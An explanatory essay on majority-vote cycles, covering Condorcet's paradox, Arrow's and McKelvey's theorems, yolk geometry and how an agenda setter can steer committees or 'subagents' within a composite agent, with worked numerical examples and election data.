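# Majority-vote cycles among subagents and the power of whoever sets the agenda

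## How three consistent voters produce a circular majority

A Condorcet cycle occurs when a group would choose option A over B by majority vote, B over C, and C over A, although each member ranks the three consistently. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785, and it became one of the founding problems of social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into one decision. Each option in the cycle loses to one of the others, so the result may depend on what the group votes on and in what order. Whoever decides that is the agenda setter, who can often decide the result as well.

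The members can also be desires within one person. Someone who wants to finish some work, sleep and eat has competing desires, and it can be useful to think of each as a subagent with its own ranking of what to do next. The person is then a composite agent, a system whose choices result from combining the preferences of several subagents. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a two-member committee ordering pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and they change the order only if neither objects. To an outsider, the committee looks like a single chooser that keeps whichever topping it already has. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It models each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and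 the whole network as a weighted geometric average of those distributions. A subagent counts as favouring the outcomes its distribution makes likely.

Neither of these systems uses majority voting, though. Wentworth's committee needs unanimity, and the neural model multiplies probabilities. To produce a cycle, a system needs both parts and a suitable aggregation rule, which is the procedure that turns the members' preferences into one choice or ranking. The best-known rule that can produce cycles is majority voting on pairs.

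### Why majority rule is attractive

With only two options, simple majority rule is hard to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists. The rule must work for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters the same, and treat both options the same. The fourth condition is that a voter's switch to an option must never harm that option and must break any tie in its favour. Even small changes to the rule can violate a condition. Miller points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) that a committee that settles ties in favour of the status quo (the option that stands unless a vote replaces it) no longer treats the options the same, and one that gives its chair a casting vote no longer treats the voters the same.

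May's theorem covers only two options, but real decisions often involve more, such as a bill, an amended bill and no bill. The obvious extension is to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. Ramon Llull proposed this in the Middle Ages, long before Condorcet.

### The example

Take a composite agent with three subagents and three options. The numbers stand for how much each subagent values each option.

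| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Subagent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Subagent 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each subagent's preferences are transitive. Subagent 1 prefers A to B and B to C, and it also prefers A to C. The other two rank the options in the same cyclic order, but one starts from B (B, C, A) and the other from C (C, A, B). The three subagents then vote on each pair of options.

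- A against B: subagents 1 and 3 vote for A, subagent 2 votes for B. A wins 2–1.
- B against C: subagents 1 and 2 vote for B, subagent 3 votes for C. B wins 2–1.
- C against A: subagents 2 and 3 vote for C, subagent 1 votes for A. C wins 2–1.

If majority preference were transitive, the first two results would imply that A beats C, but A loses to C. This happens because a different majority decides each vote, although the majorities overlap. Each subagent is on the winning side twice and the losing side once, so no subagent holds the group's circular preference.

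The votes also don't reflect how much each side gains or loses. When the group moves from B to A, subagents 1 and 3 gain 1 each and subagent 2 loses 2. Every step in the cycle follows this pattern, with a different subagent losing each time. All three options have a total value of 6, and after a full cycle each subagent is back at the value it started with.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. This group has none, which is why the order of voting affects the outcome. Suppose the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third. Suppose also that each subagent votes sincerely, choosing the option it prefers in each pair without looking ahead.

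| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a subagent that controls the order can get its favourite by holding it back. Subagent 1, for example, only has to open with B against C. If the voting never stops, the group can swap C for B, B for A and A for C indefinitely. This raises the worry that such a system is a money pump and would pay a little for each swap.

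The cycle disappears if subagent 3 ranks the options C, B, A instead of C, A, B. B then beats A with the votes of subagents 2 and 3, and beats C with the votes of subagents 1 and 2, so B is a Condorcet winner. B wins in all three voting orders, and an agenda setter who dislikes B could stop it from winning only by keeping it off the agenda.

### How often cycles happen

Whether majority cycles matter depends partly on how rarely voters' rankings produce them. The simplest calculation assumes that every voter picks a ranking at random. Three options allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations.

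We can count the cyclic combinations by asking each voter whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent voter can say yes to at most two of these questions. A majority cycle in this direction needs at least two yeses on each question, or six in total, which is the most that three consistent voters can give. So every voter must say yes exactly twice, and each question must get exactly one no. Only the three rankings in the example fit, one for each voter, and they can be assigned in six ways. The cycle in the opposite direction adds six more, for a total of 12 out of 216 combinations, or about 5.6%.

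The figure rises only a little with more voters. As their number grows, the three majority margins approach a joint normal distribution in which each pair has a correlation of −1/3, and the chance that all three point the same way round the circle approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), about 8.8%.

Adding options makes a much bigger difference. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a paper on fitting language models to people's preferences, proves that with three or more random voters, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. For three voters, we can show this by dividing the options into separate groups of three. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the rest, so with 30 options the chance that all ten groups avoid one is (17/18)¹⁰, or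 about 56%. With 300 options it is below half a percent. A cycle somewhere is a weaker condition than having no Condorcet winner, since the cycle may be among options that would lose anyway.

Real elections rarely produce such cycles. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined elections in which voters rank the candidates and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. Both American exceptions involved at least one very thin margin. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, where about 10,000 people voted, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam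 in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the Minneapolis cycle might not have occurred if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

When there is a cycle, the winner can depend on the counting method. Todd and Volić compared their own method for picking a winner in such cases with three older ones, using the 16 American and Scottish elections that lacked a Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, the older methods all picked the same winners, but the new one matched them in only six elections. In Minneapolis, for example, the new method picks Arab, while the older ones pick Worlobah.

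Surveys show even fewer cycles than ballots do. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, converting people's ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found one election without a Condorcet winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of the 8,099 sets of three options in their data, five were cyclic.

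These counts differ from the random case because real opinions have structure. Random rankings put every option last equally often, as the three subagents do, but voters who think in terms of left and right seldom put the middle option last. If all the options lie on one line, and every voter likes an option less the farther it is from that voter's favourite, majority cycles cannot occur, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Real voters don't fit this pattern exactly. In about half of the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied, describing the ratings took three underlying dimensions. But cycles still don't occur if opinions are close enough to the pattern.

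Barbaro and Kurella's Dutch case from 2017 shows how strong the effect is even when the votes are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle could have arisen in two ways. GroenLinks could have overtaken D66 while the other two results stood, or both close results could have flipped while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. Barbaro and Kurella work through the second possibility in detail. It is much harder than the margins suggest, because the only strict ranking that helps flip both results is GroenLinks, then VVD, then D66. This ranking puts the centrist party last, and only 50 respondents held it.

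All this is only partly reassuring for composite agents. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 online polls, mostly small ones on all sorts of questions, and only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. Some of the rest must be ties, which are common when few people vote, but others are cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier batch of polls with at least ten votes, compared with 1.2% of those with at least 300. A system with a handful of subagents resembles a small poll more than a national election. There is also no particular reason for hunger, tiredness and ambition to line up from left to right, and when options differ along several dimensions, the chaos theorem implies that cycles can include almost every option. The election figures also don't cover the case in which somebody picks the options to create a cycle.

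### Arrow's theorem

A different rule for combining rankings can avoid the cycle, but only by giving up another desirable property. Kenneth Arrow proved this in the mid-twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions. The rule should accept any combination of consistent rankings. It should always produce a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle. If every member prefers X to Y, the group should rank X above Y. No member should be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows. The group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how the members rank those two, not on where they rank a third option Z. With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails the second because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each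 member's ranking, never produces a cycle, but it fails the last because moving Z up or down a ballot can reverse the group's order of X and Y.

The theorem does not establish how often a given rule goes wrong, and it covers only rules that work from rankings. A rule that added up the values in the table above would use more information than Arrow allowed. He excluded that information because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

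### Voting on preferences and voting on facts

Condorcet's 1785 essay also contains a more encouraging result about majorities, the jury theorem. It applies to a group voting on a question with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. The result depends on both assumptions. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. In a 2019 talk, Mahendra Prasad illustrated a lack of independence with a preschool class in which every child copies one bully's opinion on when to cross the road, so counting the children's votes adds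 no information.

Prasad lists May's theorem and the jury theorem as separate arguments for majority rule, and the difference matters for cycles. Suppose that A, B and C have a correct order, say from safest to most dangerous, and that the voters meet Condorcet's assumptions on each pair. As the number of voters grows, the majority will get every pair right, and a correct order contains no cycle. A cycle among such voters is therefore a sign of error, and more or better voters will tend to remove it. The three subagents, however, disagree because they want different things. Subagent 1 ranks A first because it wants A most, so no evidence about the options would bring its ranking closer to the others. Extra voters do not help either. Thirty subagents, ten with each of the three rankings, produce the same cycle by 20 votes to 10.

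## The chaos theorem and how majority votes can lead almost anywhere

Adding members does not remove a cycle, but Black's condition does when every option lies on one line. Suppose three subagents have to decide how many hours to work tomorrow, and their ideal points, meaning their favourite positions in the space of options, are 2, 5 and 9 hours. Black's condition, known as single-peaked preferences, restricts only how a member ranks options on the same side of its ideal point, so the subagent that favours 5 hours may still prefer 8 hours to 4.

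Five hours beats every other proposal here. The subagents at 2 and 5 vote for it over 7 hours, and those at 5 and 9 vote for it over 3 hours. The same holds for any odd number of members, because the median member and everyone on the side away from the rival proposal form a majority. This is Black's median voter theorem, which makes the median ideal point a Condorcet winner. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that with an even number of members, every option between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten, but none is a Condorcet winner unless those two points coincide.

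Cycles cannot occur on the line because the alternatives that can beat a given option all lie on the same side of it. If most ideal points lie to the right of an option, it may lose to options on its right, but it beats everything on its left. When members also care only about distance, the group chooses whichever of two options the median member prefers, so no result would change if the subagent that wants 9 hours started wanting 14.

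### Two dimensions

Many decisions have more than one aspect. For example, a committee that sets two budget items chooses a point on a plane, with the amount for one item on each axis. We assume that the number of members is odd and that each prefers whichever of two points is nearer to their ideal point (economists call such preferences Euclidean). In a vote between two points x and y, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them then separates the members who vote for x from those who vote for y. The point with more members' ideal points on its side wins.

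The median's counterpart on the plane is the median line, a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of members, there is exactly one median line in each direction, and it passes through at least one ideal point. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use median lines to work out which points beat which.

If a median line does not pass through a point x, then x loses to every point y strictly between x and its mirror image across that line, called its reflection. The line midway between x and y lies on x's side of the median line, so the members on or beyond the median line are all nearer to y, and they are a majority.

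So a point x is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This is the geometric form of a condition that the economist Charles Plott published in 1967. The condition holds when one member's ideal point is at x and the other members' ideal points can be paired so that x lies on the straight line between the two in each pair. Their distances from x don't matter. The requirement is slightly weaker when several members share the ideal point x.

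For example, suppose five members have ideal points at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Any move away from (0, 0) takes the group farther from the central member and from at least one member of each opposite pair, so at least three of the five vote against it. The central member is equivalent to the median voter on a line. The point nearer to (0, 0) wins any vote between two points, so there are no cycles.

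A small change undoes this. If the member at (2, 0) moves to (2, 1), the point (−0.1, 0.4) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. It is closer than (0, 0) to the member at (−2, 0) (a distance of 1.94 rather than 2), the member at (0, 2) (1.60 rather than 2) and the member who moved (2.18 rather than 2.24).

The condition also applies to large electorates. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to a continuous distribution of voters. A point is unbeaten only if, for any cone of directions, the share of voters who want to move away from the point within that cone equals the share who want to move within the opposite cone. An electorate may come close to this balance, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be exact.

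When the median lines do not all meet at one point, they usually still pass through a fairly small central region. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the group, and its radius measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten option. A radius of zero means Plott's condition holds.

### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumes Euclidean preferences, at least two dimensions and no unbeaten point. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that under these assumptions, once the yolk has any size at all, a finite series of points leads from any point x to any other point y, and each point in the series beats the one before it by majority vote. Because a series also leads back from y to x, one cycle contains every point in the space,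 including points that every member considers worse than the starting point.

An agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences can use such a series to get any result, provided the members vote sincerely. Palfrey, in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his colleague, notes that the proof was constructive. It gave steps that a clever agenda setter could follow.

The yolk, which researchers defined only later, makes the reasoning easier to see. At least three median lines must touch the edge of the yolk and form a triangle around it, since otherwise a smaller circle would meet every median line. For any current position x, at least one of these three lines has x and the yolk's centre on the same side. Reflecting x through that line gives a point farther from the centre than x, because the centre is on x's side. A point just short of the reflection is also farther out, and it beats x.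 A majority will therefore always support some move away from the centre.

The setter can repeat this, and the outward movement does not die away. If x is at distance h from the line and the yolk has radius r, the reflection increases the squared distance from the centre by 4hr. Because the three lines surround the yolk, x is always more than some fixed distance from at least one of them. With enough repetitions, the setter can therefore move the group as far out as they like.

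To finish at a chosen target, the setter uses the fact that a point beats every point that is more than 2r farther from the centre of the yolk than it is. In such a pairing, the line midway between the two points misses the yolk, which lies entirely on the nearer point's side. The median line parallel to it must touch the yolk, so that median line and a majority of the voters are on the nearer point's side too. The setter therefore leads the group outward until it is more than 2r farther from the centre than the target, and then proposes the target. The target's location affects only how far out the group has to go and the last vote.

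### A path in five votes

Suppose a committee of three sets next year's spending on roads and schools. Each proposal is a point whose coordinates are the changes in roads and schools spending, in that order, in millions. Member 1 wants no change, (0, 0). Member 2 wants 4 million more for roads, (4, 0). Member 3 wants increases in both, (2, 3.46). These ideal points form an equilateral triangle, and the median lines tangent to the yolk are the triangle's three sides. The yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with its centre at (2, 1.15) and a radius of 1.15.

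The committee starts at the centre, which is equally far from all three ideal points. The table gives each member's distance from every proposal, and members prefer smaller distances.

| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | In favour of the move | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.15), the start | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | – | 0 |
| (2, −1.1) | 2.28 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1 and 2 | 2.25 |
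| (−1.9, 1.18) | 2.24 | 6.02 | 4.52 | 1 and 3 | 3.90 |
| (5.85, 5.65) | 8.13 | 5.95 | 4.43 | 2 and 3 | 5.92 |
| (5.85, −5.6) | 8.10 | 5.90 | 9.84 | 1 and 2 | 7.77 |
| (−7.7, 2.25) | 8.02 | 11.91 | 9.78 | 1 and 3 | 9.76 |

Each proposal is just short of the previous point's reflection through one side of the triangle. Reflecting the start through the bottom side gives (2, −1.15), so the first proposal is (2, −1.1). For the second, the setter reflects (2, −1.1) through the left side, which gives (−1.95, 1.18). The setter then uses the right side, the bottom and the left again, so the proposals jump back and forth across the triangle as they move outward.

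Every move wins by two votes to one, yet the committee ends with a 7.7 million cut to roads, even though no member wanted to cut roads at all. All three members prefer the starting point, which was 2.31 from each of them, to the final one, which is 8.02, 11.91 and 9.78 away, which makes the outcome Pareto-dominated.

This happens because the votes again take no account of the size of a member's loss. In each vote, each winning member gets at most 0.09 closer to its ideal point, so it would pay at most a small fee for the move, while the losing member ends up at least 2.25 farther from its own. Member 1 wins four of the five votes but is still far worse off at the end, because the third vote alone moves the outcome 5.9 farther from its ideal point.

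If the setter now offers the starting point again, all three members accept it, which completes a cycle in six votes. The setter could instead use the sixth vote to move the committee somewhere new. The last proposal is 9.76 from the centre, so it loses to every point within about 7.45 of the centre. One of these is (9, 1), which members 2 and 3 would vote for even though it raises roads spending by 9 million, far more than anyone wanted.

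### Other kinds of preferences

Real preferences rarely depend on distance alone. One member may care much more about roads than about schools, or may mind overspending more than underspending. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) therefore replaces the Euclidean assumption with two weaker ones. Each member's preferences must be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in an option do not cause sudden jumps in its value to the member. And no two members' preferences may coincide in any region of the space. Under these conditions, a majority path can generally be expected between almost any two points, including paths to Pareto-dominated ones. Similar results hold for other rules under which, however the members split into two groups, one group can decide the matter. These rules include weighted voting, provided that ties are impossible and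 no member can decide alone.

The 1979 argument is less direct than the one with reflections. It starts with the set of all points that the group can reach from x. If this set doesn't fill the whole space, it has a boundary, and Matthews (1978), a Caltech thesis, describes what preferences there would have to look like. If members' indifference curves never coincide, the whole boundary must lie along one indifference curve of a single member, who likes every point on it equally. According to Matthews, the directions in which the other members want to move must also balance in pairs at most of the boundary points, much as Plott's condition requires at an unbeaten point. Preferences hardly ever satisfy this all along a boundary, so there is usually no boundary and the group can reach every point.

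The political scientist Norman Schofield proved a different result from McKelvey's in 1978, although people often speak of a single "McKelvey–Schofield theorem". He assumed differentiable utility functions, so each member has a definite direction of improvement at every point. He asked whether a group can move in a loop along a continuous curve, with some majority preferring to keep going at every point. A group can use separate votes to reach any point it can reach along such a curve, but the reverse does not always hold.

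The committee's path above depends on jumping across median lines. If the committee had to move continuously, it would lose the majority behind a move as soon as it reached the relevant median line. Miller points out that in two dimensions this essentially confines continuous paths to the Pareto set, the options for which no alternative would be better for some members without being worse for others. For the committee, the Pareto set is the triangle, and its first move left the triangle. Schofield's theorem therefore does not support the claim that small steps can lead a group anywhere on a plane.

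With enough dimensions, majority votes can lead almost anywhere. In *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, Schofield (1983) found that, for almost all smooth preferences, a group with an odd number of members has no unbeaten point in two or more dimensions, and a group with an even number has none in three or more. One dimension above that threshold, cycles are dense in the space, and the space divides into a finite number of regions within which majority paths connect any two points. From two dimensions above the threshold, which is four or more dimensions for an odd group, there is only one such region. Jeffrey Banks later found errors in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.

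An even group needs an extra dimension because a tie does not defeat an option. Suppose four members sit at the corners of a square. Any move away from the point where the diagonals cross is a move closer to at most one of the two members on each diagonal, so it gets at most two of the four votes. Shifting the corners slightly moves the crossing point, but the new point is still undefeated, whereas the five-member example above broke down when one member moved.

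Cohen and Matthews (1980) connected the two lines of research in *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets*. They concluded that members' preferences are seldom symmetric enough to produce an unbeaten point or to prevent cycles through the whole space.

### Linked yes-or-no questions

Some sets of options don't form a space with distances. Many groups decide by answering a list of yes-or-no questions, and the answers may be logically connected. In the three subagents' cycle, for example, the majority's first two answers, A over B and B over C, rule out its third, C over A.

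A group can keep its answers consistent by taking the questions in order. It adopts the majority's answer to each question unless earlier answers rule it out, in which case it adopts the opposite. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls such procedures "priority-to-the-past". They are path-dependent if the outcome depends on the order of the questions.

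*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) describes exactly which outcomes the order of questions can produce. The majority's answers may contradict one another, so a consistent set of answers may have to depart from some of them. A consistent set of answers belongs to the Condorcet set if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. A setter who controls only the order can get any member of the Condorcet set and nothing outside it. For the three subagents, the Condorcet set consists of their own rankings, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and the majority is overruled on whichever question comes last.

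Budgets can work the same way. Suppose three members divide 10 coins among three projects by voting on whether each project should get at least one coin, at least two, and so on. The members want (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). For each project, a majority wants 5 coins, which would take 15 coins in total. If the group settles the projects one at a time, the first two get 5 coins each and the last gets nothing. If it switches between projects, it can reach any division that gives no project more than 5.

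The order of voting never matters if every logical link involves only two questions, such as "yes to the first means yes to the second". Links among more questions create path dependence, and links among still more allow a worse problem. Nehring and colleagues give an example with four options and three equally large groups of voters.

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
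| 3 | C, D, A, B |

All the voters prefer C to D. The setter starts with D against A, which D wins with the votes of groups 2 and 3. A then beats B with groups 1 and 3, and B beats C with groups 1 and 2. These three results imply the ranking D, A, B, C, which places D above C even though the group never voted on that pair. It is then too late to raise the question, because the earlier results have settled it. The committee's path also ended at an option that every member considered worse than an available alternative.

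A ranking needs at least four options for this to happen. With three options, two earlier majority decisions can force a third answer. But any two majorities share at least one voter, who accepts both decisions and so must support the answer they force. Three majorities need not share a voter, and in the example they do not.

Nehring and colleagues prove that, in general, sequential majority voting respects unanimous views in every order of questions if and only if no minimal contradiction among the answers involves more than three questions. Most problems of choosing a committee or allocating resources don't meet this condition. For rankings, at least one order always respects unanimity, so a careful designer can avoid the problem, but for many other kinds of decision no order does.

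### What the theorem does not predict

McKelvey proved that certain paths exist, but not that groups follow them. In the committee's example, someone had to calculate each proposal so that it fell just short of a reflection, and most other proposals would have led elsewhere. Feld and colleagues show that moves towards the centre are much easier to arrange than moves away from it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect outcomes to wander at random over the whole space.

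The result also requires a continuous range of options. A group choosing among five fixed proposals can move only between those five, and one of them may be a Condorcet winner within that set even if the full space has none. This is one reason, besides the left–right structure of opinion, that the theorem is compatible with the scarcity of cycles in real elections.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, objected to the conclusion that "anything can happen" in politics. They argued that stability and instability are properties of models, and that whether a model describes an actual committee is an empirical question. They cited experiments that Fiorina and Plott published in 1978, in which cycling was free to occur but the committees did not appear to behave as the theorem might suggest. They also discussed models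 of majority rule that make predictions without assuming an unbeaten option. One gives each outcome a probability based on how hard it is for a majority to move from one point to another. Another, Gerald Kramer's model of repeated elections, leads towards a small central set of policies.

Fiorina and Shepsle also warn against the opposite inference, that a group with an unbeaten option will settle on it. In their example, four voters rank five options, and a proposal needs three votes to replace the current one. Four of the options form a cycle, each beating the next by three votes to one. The fifth is unbeaten because it ties two–two with each of the others. If the group starts with one of the other four, the fifth never gets the three votes it needs, and the group can keep cycling even though a stable outcome exists.

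## What control of the agenda gives, and what limits it

In Fiorina and Shepsle's example, nobody in particular chooses which options the voters compare. Feld and colleagues, by contrast, define agenda control as the influence one person has over the outcome by deciding alone which options the group votes on and in what order, except that the status quo is always one of the options. The group then follows the amendment procedure, voting on the first two options, then on the winner against the third, and so on until one option is left.

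Under McKelvey's theorem, the setter can reach any outcome, but only under conditions that favor the setter. The setter must know every member's preferences, and the members must vote sincerely and notice even tiny differences between options. The setter must also be free to start from the status quo and make as many proposals as needed, however far apart.

### Small errors and small gains

In the roads-and-schools committee, the agenda setter needs precise knowledge of the members' preferences. The first proposal on the path cut schools spending by 1.1 million, and it passed with the vote of member 1, who wanted no change. If member 1 had wanted just 30,000 more for schools, the starting point would have been closer to its ideal point than the proposal was, and the proposal would have lost.

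The winners also gained very little, at most 0.09 per vote, so members who ignored gains below 0.1 would have rejected every proposal. A setter can leave a margin for error by stopping farther short of each reflection, but each vote then moves the group less far from the centre, so the path needs more votes.

### How far a number of votes can go

Even a setter who knows everything can move sincere voters only a limited distance in one vote. If the yolk has radius r, a point beats every point more than 2r farther from the yolk's centre. One vote can therefore move the group outward by at most 2r, and k votes can take it from distance d to at most d + 2kr. The committee in the example started at the centre with r = 1.15, so five votes could take it no farther than 11.5, and its path reached 9.76.

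An agenda setter can move the outcome toward the centre in one or two votes. Feld and colleagues show that from any status quo outside the yolk, one vote can reach some point inside it. One vote can reach the centre itself if the status quo is more than 2r away from it, and any point in the yolk if the status quo is more than 3r away. Two votes can always reach any chosen point that is closer to the centre than the status quo, even if the voters look ahead. So a setter with moderate aims needs very few of McKelvey's conditions, and the limits mostly affect setters who want something extreme.

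Once the group is outside the yolk, a proposal to move straight outward always loses. A point at distance d beats every point within an angle of arccos(r/d) of the outward direction. This angle is 60 degrees at a distance of 2r and 84 degrees at 10r. Short steps outside that angle can still take the group farther out, but they add little distance once the group is far from the centre. To gain close to the maximum of 2r in one vote, the setter has to send the group to the other side of the centre, which is why the committee's path jumped back and forth in ever larger steps.

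A group can prevent such jumps by limiting how much a proposal may differ from the current position. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect for a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6. Without the step limit, one vote could move the position up to 2 units farther from the yolk's center.

| Distance from centre | Greatest distance after one more vote | Gain as a share of the maximum without a step limit |
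|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.583 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.083 | 54% |
| 7 | 7.810 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.583 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.395 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.199 | 10% |

These numbers come from a simple formula. A step at angle θ to the direction of the centre can reach a point that beats the current one only if the step is no longer than 2d cos θ + 2r. By the law of cosines, a step of length s then adds at most 2rs to the squared distance from the centre, which is 12 in this case. Going from distance 2 to distance 30 therefore takes at least 75 votes, compared with 14 if there is no step limit. Feld and colleagues suspected that on a plane a step limit eventually stops outward movement, but did not try to prove it.

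All these limits scale with the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points in most groups, and probably to shrink as members join. A composite agent with only three subagents may therefore get little protection from the agenda setter. In the committee's triangle, the yolk covers 60% of the Pareto set.

### Voters who look ahead

If the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, members can use sophisticated voting, which means working out where each vote will lead by reasoning backwards from the last one.

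In the three subagents' cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the agenda is A against B, with the winner then facing C. Sincere voters choose A in the first vote and C in the second. Sophisticated voters foresee that A would lose to C in the second vote and B would beat C, so they treat the first vote as a choice between C and B. Subagents 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins. Subagent 1 votes against A, its favourite, because a win for A would lead to C, its least favourite.

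In this case, foresight changes which order the setter needs but doesn't weaken the setter, because each option still wins under one of the three orders. To get A, the setter opens with B against C if the subagents are sincere, and with C against A if they are sophisticated.

With four options, foresight can prevent the setter from reaching an outcome. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same rankings as the four-option example above, but with the options relabelled. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, group 2 ranks them B, C, D, A, and group 3 ranks them C, D, A, B. The status quo is C. The setter has no vote and ranks the options D, A, B, C, so every voter prefers the status quo to the setter's favourite, D.

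If the voters are sincere, the setter proposes B, then A, then D, and each proposal wins. If the voters are sophisticated and the agenda is fixed, the setter can do no better than A, which it gets by announcing A and then B. In the last vote, B would beat C but lose to A, so the first vote, A against C, is in effect a choice between A and B, and A wins.

The setter can't get D because C covers it. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. C beats D, and it also beats A, the only option D can beat. The options that no other option covers form the uncovered set. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that, with a fixed amendment agenda and sophisticated voters, the setter can get exactly the options that the status quo does not cover.

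If the status quo does not cover an option, that option either beats the status quo or beats another option that beats the status quo. So if the status quo is at distance d from the centre, the option is at most d + 2r away in the first case and d + 4r in the second. The roads-and-schools committee, starting from the centre, could end up no more than 4.6 away, however long the agenda. Shepsle and Weingast thought the setter could still typically get close to the setter's own ideal point. Feld and colleagues reply that the examples behind this view had only three voters, and that the limit is much tighter in larger groups with smaller yolks.

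The limit also depends on the amendment procedure. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz point out that many real agendas, including those of the US Congress, use other procedures, which give the agenda more influence even over strategic voters.

One alternative is the successive procedure, in which the group votes yes or no on each proposal in turn, adopts the first one it accepts, and keeps the status quo if it rejects them all. Suppose the setter in the four-option example announces D, then A, then B. If the voters reached B, they would accept it, because B beats C. Knowing this, they would accept A, which beats B, and so they accept D, which beats A, in the first vote. Ali and colleagues note that with a fixed agenda of this kind, the setter can get any option that a chain of majority votes connects to the status quo. Foresight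 therefore protects the voters no more than sincere voting does.

### A setter who proposes in real time

Many setters don't have to announce an agenda in advance. They make a proposal, see how the vote goes and then decide what to propose next. Feld and colleagues assumed that voters then have no real alternative to voting sincerely, since they don't know what is coming. But voters who know the setter's preferences and the number of rounds left can predict the next proposals. Ali and colleagues find that the setter often gets everything even then.

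In the four-option example, C is the status quo and there are three rounds of voting. The table shows where the group will end up from each current option.

| Current option | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | D | D |
| B | A | D | D |
| C | B | A | D |
| D | D | D | D |

In the last round, the setter proposes their favorite among the options that beat the current one. These choices give the first column of outcomes. Now suppose the group still has C with two rounds left, and the setter proposes B. If the voters reject B, they will end up with it anyway in the last round, whereas if they accept it, they will end up with A. A majority prefers A to B, so the proposal passes.

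With three rounds left, the setter again proposes B. This time, rejecting B leads to A, and accepting it leads to D. Groups 2 and 3 prefer D to A, so they accept. The setter then proposes A and finally D, and the same two groups pass both, because each vote is again, in effect, a choice between D and A.

All three groups would have preferred to keep C. They could have kept it by agreeing to reject every proposal, but the model doesn't allow binding agreements. Without one, if C survived the first round, group 3 would help pass the move towards A, since it prefers A to B. Ali and colleagues leave open how much protection voting blocs would give.

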